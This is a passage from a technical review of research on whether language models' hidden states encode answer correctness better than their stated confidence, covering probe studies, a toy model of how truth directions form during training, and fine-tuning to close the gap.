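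Several of these trends may have causes other than model size. The two Llama models differ in post-training, and so do the Qwen 7B and 32B models. GPT2-XL and GPT-J were trained by different developers on different data.

Villuri and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest because it tests three model sizes from one family on the same questions. It is good evidence that output probabilities can catch up with a probe as models grow, when the task is to judge supplied conclusions. But nearly all the narrowing happened between 0.6B and 4B, and the task was already easy for the 4B model. On a harder spatial task, the 0.6B model's gap was 0.118, and the researchers did not train probes for that task on larger models.

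The type of stated signal seems to matter more than size. In every pair that used written confidence, the larger model still had a gap of at least 0.08. The 8B forecaster had no such gap after training for the task.

The gap could also narrow because the internal signal gets worse. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a linear probe on the question alone predicted whether a model knew the answer, with an AUROC of 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B. The labels came from each model's own answers, so the larger models' remaining failures may have been harder to recognise. The study did not measure stated confidence, but if a decline like this narrowed the gap, the smaller gap would not mean that a model had become better at reporting its uncertainty.

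None of these studies reports both a correctness probe and written confidence for three or more sizes of one family, with the same post-training and on the models' own answers. Ghosh and colleagues came close with four instruction-tuned sizes of Qwen2.5, and they released the models' responses. Retraining the probes on their data to predict correctness could provide a first estimate for sizes up to 7B. But with only 100 test questions for each combination of model and task, a small change in the gap would be hard to detect.

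## How linear truth signals form during training

Most of the comparisons so far used finished models, which show how well a probe can read truth but not why training makes it readable. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a task that doesn't directly reward separating true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict the second.

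They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the events were in the second group. If these were scattered at random, 0.044% of pairs of events from the same article would both be in that group, but the actual figure was 0.090%. This is only indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place therefore counts as containing a "false" event.

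### Why the truth of the context helps prediction

In real text, truth correlates with style, topic and source. Ravfogel and colleagues removed those cues by generating artificial sequences of four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ the whole sequence is true, so y = g(x) and y′ = g(x′). Otherwise the generator draws both attributes at random from a set of A attributes.

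When a model has memorised every correct attribute and must predict y′, we can work out in three steps how much it gains from knowing whether the sequence is true.

1. A model that knows predicts y′ perfectly in true sequences, for a loss of 0. In false sequences it can only spread its probability evenly, for a loss of log A.
2. A model that ignores the first pair does best by giving g(x′) a probability of about ρ and sharing the other 1 − ρ among all the attributes. Its loss is −log ρ in true sequences and log A − log(1 − ρ) in false ones.
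3. Knowing the truth therefore saves −log ρ in true sequences and −log(1 − ρ) in false ones. Averaged over both kinds, the saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The result is exact only in the limit of very many attributes. Tracking truth saves 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The saving depends on the data and not on model size.

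### How a single layer can compute truth

The toy model is a transformer with one layer. At each token, it averages transformed versions of all the tokens so far and adds the result to the current token's vector. It then applies layer normalisation, which here divides the vector by its length. In the simplest version, every token has equal weight in the average, and training changes only the matrix W that transforms the tokens. Apart from some terms for position, the trained matrix does the following:

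W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

The vectors e_x and e_y represent the subject and attribute as inputs. Adding u_y to a hidden state makes the model more likely to output y. The subject that y belongs to is g⁻¹(y). The coefficients α and β are positive.

For the pair France and Paris, the subject contributes "minus France, plus Paris as an output", and the attribute contributes "plus France, minus Paris as an output". These contributions cancel, completely so if the coefficients are equal. For France and Rome, the attribute contributes "plus Italy, minus Rome as an output", and nothing cancels. The sum of the two contributions is therefore longer for a false pair than for a true one, and the difference in squared length is

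2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

As long as this quantity is not zero, a linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones after layer normalisation.

Before normalisation, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones, because each hidden state is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. For example, the hidden states for the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome add up to the same total as those for the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so the two true pairs also get the same total score as the two false pairs. The probe therefore cannot put both true pairs above a cut-off and both false pairs below it.

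Layer normalisation makes the difference in length linearly detectable. The hidden state at every first attribute contains the same component marking its position in the sequence. Layer normalisation divides the hidden state by its length, so this component becomes smaller when the length is greater. If all four coefficients are 1 and the other position terms cancel, the vector's length is √2 for a true pair and √3 for a false one. After division, the position component is 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them perfectly using this component alone.

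The same rescaling improves the prediction of y′. After a true pair, the model's output scores are larger and it strongly favours the correct attribute of x′. After a false pair, the scores are smaller and the correct attributes of x and x′ share the highest score, so the prediction is less confident.

### Facts first, then truth

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large gradient steps can build this structure in a simplified version of the model. The first step, on the loss for y, links each subject to its attribute. The second step, on the same loss, also makes W subtract the subject's own vector, because normalisation lets the attribute's share of the hidden state grow only if another part shrinks.

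The third step uses the loss for y′. By then, the first subject pulls the prediction towards g(x), which interferes with predicting g(x′). W learns to use y to cancel that pull, but the cancellation works only when y is the correct attribute of x, so truth becomes readable. The model has to memorise the facts first, because until then there is no pull to cancel.

These steps do not require false sequences. The structure appears even when ρ = 1, although knowing the truth then does not improve prediction. But when the researchers also trained the attention weights, a model that saw only true sequences learned to ignore the first pair, and no truth signal formed. The saving H(ρ) may therefore matter mainly because it trains the model to keep using the context.

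They also trained every part of a one-layer model on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of sequences true. Within 1,000 batches, the model completed over 99% of true sequences correctly. It also gave the memorised attribute a probability close to 1 in false sequences, where that attribute was nearly always wrong. The truth signal appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, or about a million sequences. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability after a false pair. As in the simpler version, a probe could separate true from false only after layer normalisation.

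A higher share of true sequences delayed the second phase, as expected, because learning the signal then had less benefit. The signal still formed when 99.9% of sequences were true, but there is no theory yet of how long the delay should be.

Ordinary small transformers with 2, 5 or 9 layers went through the same two phases when they learned real facts from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. The researchers paired true statements with true ones and false with false. Memorisation took about the same time at every depth, but the time the models took to become less confident after false statements varied more. Each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment cannot explain why a truth probe trained on one topic often works on another.

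### From the toy model to Pythia

The predictions of a full-sized model also depend on whether the preceding text is true. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete statements about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true statements as after two false ones. Moving the hidden states at layer 11 towards the average for true statements made the correct answer more probable, even after false statements. This is evidence that the truth direction affects predictions, but not that it formed the way it does in the toy model.

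The evidence about training comes from tests of saved Pythia-6.9B checkpoints on sets of four CounterFact statements. The first three statements in each set formed the context and were either all true or all false. Memorisation is the share of last statements that the model completed correctly. The entropy difference is how much more uncertain the model's prediction was after a false context than after a true one. The probe predicted whether the context was true.

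| Training step | Memorisation | Entropy difference | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 0.772 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| 130,000 | 0.858 | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Memorisation, the entropy difference and the probe's accuracy rose during overlapping periods of training. By step 20,000, memorisation had reached 75% of its final value and the entropy difference 69%, and the probe had made 77% of its eventual gain over guessing. The model never had most of the facts memorised while the probe was still close to chance. This is much more overlap than Ravfogel and colleagues suggest when they describe the results as resembling the two phases, with a jump in memorisation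 followed by a slower rise in the other two measures.

The researchers suggest that the phases overlap because new facts appear throughout a real model's training. Each fact might still go through two phases at its own time, but these averages cannot show whether it does. The probe scores are also noisy. The untrained model's AUROC was 0.383, when it should have been near 0.5.

The larger difference between Pythia-6.9B and the toy model is the mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation makes truth linearly readable in Pythia-6.9B, where the signal instead builds gradually over many layers. They present the toy model as one way a truth direction can arise, and in Pythia it probably arises another way.

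In the OLMo-3 models that Wu and Wei tested, truth-probe error also fell as pretraining went on.

### When information becomes readable and when the model uses it

A probe might read the right answer before the model can produce it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested this with information supplied in the prompt. Each prompt paired several names with single-word tasks, as in "lock: balance", then added distracting tokens and asked for one of the tasks. A linear probe predicted the right word from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. With six pairings, guessing among the words in the prompt is right 16.7% of the time.

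Probe accuracy rose during training in the Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, reaching 65% to 71%. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it ended close to chance. This looks like a threshold in model size followed by a plateau, as in the results for correctness probes on simple factual recall. Factual knowledge cannot explain the threshold here, because the prompt contains all the information needed for the task.

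The plateau is less certain than the threshold. These probes all read a fixed middle layer, which may have hidden differences among the larger models. In a separate experiment that chose the layer using other data, accuracy on the 1.4B model reached 97%. The fixed layer probably does not explain the failure of the 410M model, which stayed at or below 15% in another experiment that also selected the layer.

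Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a probe's accuracy with the model's own accuracy during the training of Pythia 1.4B. From the first checkpoint to the last, the probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's reached only 61%. The gap widened by about 18 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training steps. But they could not show that the probe started improving first. They estimated that the model started improving after 15% more training steps than the probe, with a confidence interval from 21% fewer to 63% more. The probe was already better than guessing at the first checkpoint, so it is unknown when it started improving.

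As training progressed, a probe also found the right word more often when the model made an error. In another set of 400 trials at each checkpoint, it did so in 75 of 330 errors (23%) after 1,000 steps and in 225 of 272 (83%) at the end of training.

A model can output a wrong answer even when its output scores contain enough information to identify the right one, so finding the right answer in the hidden state does not prove that the output layer discarded it. Suppose a model always gives option A a score of 0, and gives option B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model will always choose A, but B's score is enough to identify the right option. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore trained one classifier on the final hidden state and another on the output scores of all 25 possible words. On 193 errors at the end of training, they found no detectable difference between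 the two. The test is weak because the classifiers were right on only 14% and 18% of these errors, which is about the guessing rate.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, reports a clearer delay in small transformers trained on tasks such as sorting and multiplication. Just before an 85-million-parameter model learned to reverse a list of five digits, it got no whole answers right, while a linear probe correctly predicted 77% of the individual tokens. Whole-answer accuracy is a stricter measure, since five tokens that each had an independent 77% chance of being right would all be right only 27% of the time. Billa also notes that a probe can score well on some tasks even when the model's weights are random, because the probe itself learns part of the task.

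Interventions suggest that a model can respond to the right information before a probe can reliably find it. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed hidden states towards a chosen word in trials that Pythia 1.4B had got wrong. After 8,000 training steps, pushing towards the correct word fixed 239 of 298 errors, but pushing towards the word the probe predicted fixed only 56. By the end of training, pushing towards the correct word fixed 241 of 271 errors, and pushing towards the predicted word fixed 174. Better probe predictions are a natural explanation for the rise from 56 to 174, but the researchers did not record the individual results needed to confirm it.

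Post-training can also change both signals. During supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 7B, errors on the pairing task fell from 194 to 58 per 400, and probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95%. During reinforcement learning on code in a related model, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the starting model fell from 86% to 71%, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79%. Researchers studying training therefore need to fit a new probe at each checkpoint to avoid exaggerating how much information disappears.

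### Consistent falsehoods and unstable progress

In the toy model, a subject's "true" attribute is the one that appears with it most often, and false attributes are random. Real falsehoods are often popular misconceptions or parts of a consistent story, which are much easier to learn than random ones.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how much this matters by training transformers on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Each model's score was the probability it gave the correct solution, divided by the combined probability of that solution and every incorrect solution the data generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

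When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model scored 59%. When they all followed one consistent wrong rule, it scored 49%, so it had no preference for the truth. Models of five larger sizes, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scored between 54% and 57% for random errors and between 49% and 51% for a consistent rule. However, the 86M model slightly preferred the correct solution, at 56%, when a different consistent rule changed only the first multiplication in each problem.

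Krestnikov measured output probabilities and did not train probes, but the results suggest that training a model to predict text favours correct answers mainly when the errors are unpredictable. They also suggest that larger models are no better at rejecting a consistent falsehood. A truth direction learned this way could easily put a widespread misconception on the "true" side.

Progress during training may also be less steady than it appears from a few checkpoints. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-3 checkpoints examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, followed by surprising but true claims, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury". A model that judges by plausibility will get these wrong. The checkpoints switched repeatedly between judging by truth and judging by plausibility, even late in training.

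The switches could be extreme on other tasks. In one arithmetic test, the examples had the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, which could lead the model to continue the sequence instead of doing the sum. The 32B model's accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

Larger models followed the misleading pattern less often, though they still did so on harder tasks. These tests measured outputs, so truth may have remained readable in the hidden states throughout. A probe study with closely spaced checkpoints could test this.

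### What this account predicts about size

In the toy model, truth is readable only for facts the model has memorised. This supports the view that much of the fall in probe error that Wu and Wei measured comes from larger models' greater knowledge.

The account gives no reason to expect steady improvement with size for facts that every model has memorised, because the saving H(ρ) is the same for all models trained on the same data. When Ravfogel and colleagues varied the width of the hidden state and the number of facts in their one-layer model, the truth signal was present at x′ in every case except the narrowest width, 32. This suggests that the signal requires a minimum model size and plateaus above it.

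The account does not explain why the error of truth probes follows a power law, or why the directions for different kinds of statement become aligned in larger models. The toy data contain only one relation and no negation, so alignment across relations or between affirmed and negated statements cannot arise. The account also explains little about stated confidence. The truth of the context changes how strongly the toy model predicts the next attribute, but its training does not teach it to report whether its own answer is right.

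## Why stated confidence can fall short of the internal signal

A probe usually ranks a model's answers better than the model's written confidence does when both are tested on the same questions. The model may compute an estimate of whether its answer is correct that its written confidence doesn't reflect. Alternatively, the probe may combine features that correlate with correctness but that the model never uses to make such an estimate. Both explanations predict the same gap in AUROC, so measuring the gap cannot distinguish between them. Experiments that change the hidden states, or train the model to state its confidence differently, give more direct evidence.

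### From the answer to the stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B produces a confidence rating. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's answer, followed by a request for a confidence level. The experiments suggest that the model mostly computes its confidence at the line break right after the answer and retrieves the result later, rather than computing it at the last token of the prompt, after the request.

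One experiment used steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state while the model runs. The vectors separated high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Steering changed the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the last token of the prompt. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a different question. When the replacement came from a low-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. With a shorter prompt, blocking the last token's access to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, while blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The model therefore does not seem to reassess its answer when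 asked how confident it is, but these effects are partial and other routes probably contribute.

The stored signal is more than a copy of the output probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Even with this extra information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

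*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found that probes on five open models outperformed the models' stated confidence even when the models gave it after answering. Asking for confidence after the answer instead of before it changed the probes' lead in AUROC from 0.11 to 0.10 on factual questions, from 0.05 to 0.07 on maths and from 0.09 to 0.15 on logic. The gap therefore doesn't seem to come from asking models before their confidence has formed.

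### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the direction that predicts accuracy with the one that predicts stated confidence. They measured a model's accuracy on each question as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. In Qwen2.5 7B, a linear probe for accuracy reached an R² of 0.55 on test questions, and a probe for stated confidence reached 0.85. The cosine of the angle between their weight vectors is

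cos(w_a, w_c) = w_a·w_c / (‖w_a‖ ‖w_c‖),

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Ji, Yu and colleagues, in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, had found something similar. A single linear feature governed how uncertain a model's wording sounded, and it correlated only moderately with the model's semantic uncertainty.

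An invented example with two-entry hidden states shows why the angle matters. Suppose an easy question produces the hidden state (2, 1) and a hard one produces (−2, 1). The accuracy direction is (1, 0), so the accuracy scores are 2 and −2, which σ converts into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The model's stated confidence depends on a different direction:

| Confidence direction | Cosine with accuracy direction | Confidence, easy question | Confidence, hard question |
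|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (0.26, 0.97) | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| (−0.63, 0.78) | −0.63 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

In the first row, the model states the same confidence for both questions, although a probe can separate them perfectly. Steering can correct this. Adding (0, 1) to the easy question's hidden state gives (2, 2) and a confidence of 0.88. Subtracting (0, 3) from the hard question's hidden state gives (−2, −2) and a confidence of 0.12. Neither change affects the accuracy score, because both are at right angles to the accuracy direction.

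But a right angle alone does not make stated confidence uninformative. With the same two directions, the two scores would have agreed perfectly if the hidden states had been (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Near-right angles are also common in spaces with many dimensions. Hidden states in Qwen2.5 7B have 3,584 entries, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or about 0.017. A cosine below 0.04 is therefore about what two unrelated directions would give. In Cohen and colleagues' study, even correctness probes trained on different question sets pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

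Miao and Ungar's further tests are better evidence. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence, then removed one set at a time. Removing the accuracy directions left a probe for stated confidence with 96% to 99% of its R², and removing the confidence directions left a probe for accuracy with 72% to 96%. Neither set explained more than 6% of the variation in the other quantity. In this model, the directions that predict stated confidence contain little information about accuracy.

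The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed difference-of-means directions for accuracy and confidence. The cosine between them reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but dropped as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The different instructions, or preparation for solving the problem, must have caused the reversal.

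### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar changed stated confidence with a steering vector computed from prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence. On maths problems, increasing the vector's strength from −0.75 to +0.75 times the typical length of a hidden state raised Mistral 7B's average confidence from 23% to 99%. A vector computed only from maths also raised confidence on trivia, from 6% to 77% in Llama 3.1 8B but only from 53% to 64% in Qwen2.5 7B. Vectors from the base models also changed confidence in their instruction-tuned versions, so post-training had not erased the confidence direction.

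They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to push. For each question, the probe estimated how likely the model was to answer correctly, and a fitted curve gave the push that would produce that confidence on average. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on maths problems in all three models:

| Model | ECE without steering | ECE with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
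| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The improvement is large, but the method used labelled questions to fit the probe and the curve. Shen found that rescaling stated confidence with 200 labelled questions can also remove most calibration error. Miao and Ungar did not compare their method with this rescaling or report AUROC. Their experiment shows that researchers can use a probe to set the stated number, but because the probe read the accuracy signal, it does not show that the model could read the signal itself. All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the two directions are closer together in larger models.

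### Reporting a change to the hidden states

A model can also learn to report a signal long after a probe can first read it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tracked this across pretraining checkpoints and the released base models of 7B and 32B OLMo 3. They studied artificial changes to hidden states rather than the correctness of answers, and they did not cover post-training.

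Each prompt listed nine short sentences. While the model processed one of them, the researchers added the same vector to the hidden states of all its words, leaving the text unchanged. The prompt then asked which sentence had changed "from the inside". A linear probe predicted the same thing from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Guessing is right 11.1% of the time. These are the results for the 32B model, with the added vector four times the typical length of a hidden state:

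| Checkpoint | Layer changed | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The model learned to report the location from pretraining alone. But changing layer 6 instead of layer 0 more than halved its accuracy, so a large gap in one setting does not mean that the model is generally unable to report such changes. The early gap may also exaggerate the difference between reading and reporting, because the probe learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model got no examples and may not yet have been able to follow the question.

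The probe's success before training shows that a signal can be readable without reflecting a judgement by the model. In a separate test on three networks with random weights, a probe found the changed sentence 31.5% of the time when the added vector was eight times the typical length. These networks had learned nothing, so the probe must have detected a trace of the vector that the architecture passes along automatically. This objection applies less to truth probes, which Bao and colleagues found performed close to chance on a model with random weights.

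Rubin and colleagues' comparisons at a fixed setting all use the 32B model, so they do not show whether stated confidence reflects more of what a probe can read in larger models. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a similar gap in multi-step tasks. Hidden states clearly indicated when a computation was using corrupted input, but stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final output looked plausible.

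### Training a model to report more

If the shortfall comes from how the model reports its confidence, training should be able to reduce it. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of right answers to each question determined the confidence the model should learn to state for it, from 5% for none to 95% for ten.

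The signal Cacioli calls self-consistency is a count of right answers, so computing it requires an answer key. A model that repeats a wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, but its target here is 5%. The targets are closer to the ones Kadavath and colleagues used to train P(IK) than to agreement among samples. The use of an answer key also explains why the count itself had an AUROC of 0.999 on new questions.

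The pre-registered version of the experiment failed. To avoid training on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions for which the most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model had little chance to learn when to state low confidence. After training, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%.

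After seeing the first result, Cacioli changed the training set to all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so practice with the format cannot explain the gain. However, the model almost always stated one of two confidence values. It gave about half its answers a confidence of 5%, and 22% of those were right. It gave the other half 95%, and 77% of those were right.

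Accuracy again fell by 7.5 percentage points, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence. The stated confidence also had a lower AUROC than the best probe on the original model, which scored 0.837. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC was only 0.616.

Cacioli's follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), used a probe's score as the training target instead. This gives the model graded examples of confidence even when its sampled answers are nearly all right or all wrong. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The study covered eight instruction-tuned models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, their average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%, while probes on seven of the eight reached an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88.

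In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning brought the discrimination of stated confidence to between 91% and 115% of the probe's. Values above 100% are possible because training can change the hidden states, while a probe has to use them as they are. At 70B, the method needed two stages and closed only 66% of the gap, and even that required reading the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens instead of the number the model wrote. Difficulty at one model size is weak evidence of a trend, but it does not suggest that reporting automatically gets easier as models grow.

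The study also patched hidden states, copying them from one run into another. Patching at the token where the model states its confidence transferred most of the effect of training in either direction, but patching in the middle of the question did not. Patching at the confidence token also left 83% of answers unchanged, which suggests that it mostly affects how the model states its confidence, not how it answers.

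### What writing a number leaves out

Some of the signal is lost only at the last step, when the model chooses a number to write. Suppose a model puts 60% probability on writing 0.9 and 40% on writing 0.8 for one answer, and 90% and 10% for another. The expected values are 0.86 and 0.89, but the model is most likely to write 0.9 for both.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, measured this loss in Qwen3 models solving maths problems. They compared the number each model wrote with the expected number, calculated from the probabilities of the digits. These are the results before their own training:

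| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26.8% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| AUROC of the written number | 0.691 | 0.641 | 0.640 |
| AUROC of the expected number | 0.717 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| Difference | 0.026 | 0.124 | 0.132 |

As the models grew, the confidence number they wrote became less informative, while the expected number computed from their output probabilities became more informative. Nearly all of this change happened between 1.7B and 4B. Both signals concern the same answers, so the opposite trends are hard to explain by larger models making mistakes that are harder to detect. The comparison doesn't use a probe, but it is still some of the clearest evidence that a larger model can have a better signal without stating a better confidence.

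Fan and colleagues then trained the models in a way that avoids writing a number. They added two special tokens, H for high confidence and L for low, and defined confidence as

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)) = σ(z_H − z_L),

where z_H and z_L are the model's output scores for the two tokens. Like P(True), this has the form of a linear probe on the last hidden state. The difference is that training adjusts the hidden states as well as the weights that read them.

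This readout is differentiable, so a small change in the model's weights produces a small, calculable change in c. Training can therefore directly reduce the squared difference between c and a target. The target is the average of two values: whether the answer was right, and the share of eight sampled answers to that question that were right. Written confidence can't be trained this way, because a small change in the weights usually leaves a written "0.9" unchanged. Methods that train it have to sample numbers and reward the good ones.

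The table compares the readout with RLCR, the method that produced the best-calibrated written numbers at each size.

| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout: ECE / AUROC | 0.115 / 0.905 | 0.116 / 0.884 | 0.094 / 0.933 |
| RLCR: ECE / AUROC | 0.145 / 0.853 | 0.186 / 0.836 | 0.167 / 0.837 |
| Advantage in ECE | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.073 |
| Advantage in AUROC | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.096 |

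Fan and colleagues conclude that the readout's calibration advantage over RLCR widens with model size. Most of the increase came between 1.7B and 4B, where RLCR's ECE got worse and the readout's stayed the same. The advantage in AUROC grew only between 4B and 8B. The comparison used one training run per method and size, so the results support a larger advantage at 8B than at 1.7B, but not a steady trend.

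Much of the gap can arise at the last step, when the model writes its confidence as a number. In another 8B result, after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the written number had an AUROC of 0.820, while the expected number, computed from the digit probabilities, had 0.886. A separate classifier trained to predict correctness at the same point reached 0.902 on a similar model. Using the expected number therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between the written number and the classifier, without extra training. That share is rough, because the classifier came from a separate run and the AUROC of written confidence varied considerably between runs.

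### Unreported judgement or useful correlation

These results suggest that at least part of the gap arises because models fail to report a signal they have. The digit probabilities are part of the model's own output, so a researcher does not have to assemble that signal from features the model leaves unused. Kumaran and colleagues also found a signal that the model uses to set its stated confidence. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) reports that probes can begin to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones in the middle layers, at tokens between the answer and the confidence value. Later layers could still use this information, yet the model states high confidence in both cases.

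Stated confidence sometimes ranks answers well but is poorly calibrated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the 8B forecaster's stated confidence ranked forecasts as well as a probe did, but forecasts with a stated probability of 0.75 came true only 44% of the time. Simple recalibration could correct that. Cho and colleagues found that P(True) did about as well as their probes on standard question sets. The probes did much better on TruthfulQA's misconceptions, where a model may rate a popular falsehood as likely to be true.

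Successful fine-tuning shows that the information was available, or that the model could learn to compute it. It does not show that the original model had already made a judgement, because training, like fitting a probe, can combine features that the model did not previously use as a judgement.

There is also direct evidence that probes read information the model does not use. Kumaran and colleagues predicted correctness from hidden states at tokens where steering had no effect on stated confidence. The location signal in random networks is a more extreme example.

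Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the internal error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". On maths solutions from Qwen2.5 3B, a probe had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.721 for P(True) and 0.674 for stated confidence. The model rated its wrong solutions 4.55 out of 5 on average, and its right ones 4.87. But using the signal to improve the answers mostly failed. Steering raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. Using the probe to choose the best of twelve solutions gave 62% accuracy, while choosing the most common answer gave 75%.

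A simpler explanation for the second failure is that the probe mainly detects hard problems. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the average probe scores for the 3B model differed by only 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(0.55/√2), or 0.65. A probe with that AUROC is of limited use for choosing among solutions to one problem. Recognising hard problems is still useful for stating confidence, but the model failed at stating confidence too.

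These interventions also tried to change the model's answers rather than its confidence. A model could judge a solution accurately and still be unable to write a better one, so the failures do not show that the judgement is missing. Copying hidden states from a correct solution into an incorrect one sometimes reduced accuracy to zero, but the copying replaces much more than the error signal and could disrupt any calculation.

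Yuan and colleagues' results by size do not settle the matter either. In cross-validation on 100 problems, probe AUROC was above 0.9 for the 1.5B, 3B, 32B and 72B Qwen2.5 models but only 0.67 for the 7B and 0.76 for the 14B, the two most accurate models. The 72B model solved only 33% of the problems, against 65% for the 14B model, so some of the 72B model's failures may have had an unusual cause that was easy to detect. The cross-validated scores are also unreliable, since the 1.5B probe's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.72 on new problems.

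Cho and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's answers depend on the correctness direction. Steering along it changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points. After they erased the direction, probes did no better than chance, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses the direction.

A more decisive experiment would shift an untuned model's hidden states along the accuracy direction after it completes its answer, then measure its stated confidence. If confidence changed as expected, the model would already be using the signal, but too weakly; if confidence did not change, the signal would be available but unused. Miao and Ungar steered only along the confidence direction, so they did not test this. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether larger models use the signal more or only contain more of it.
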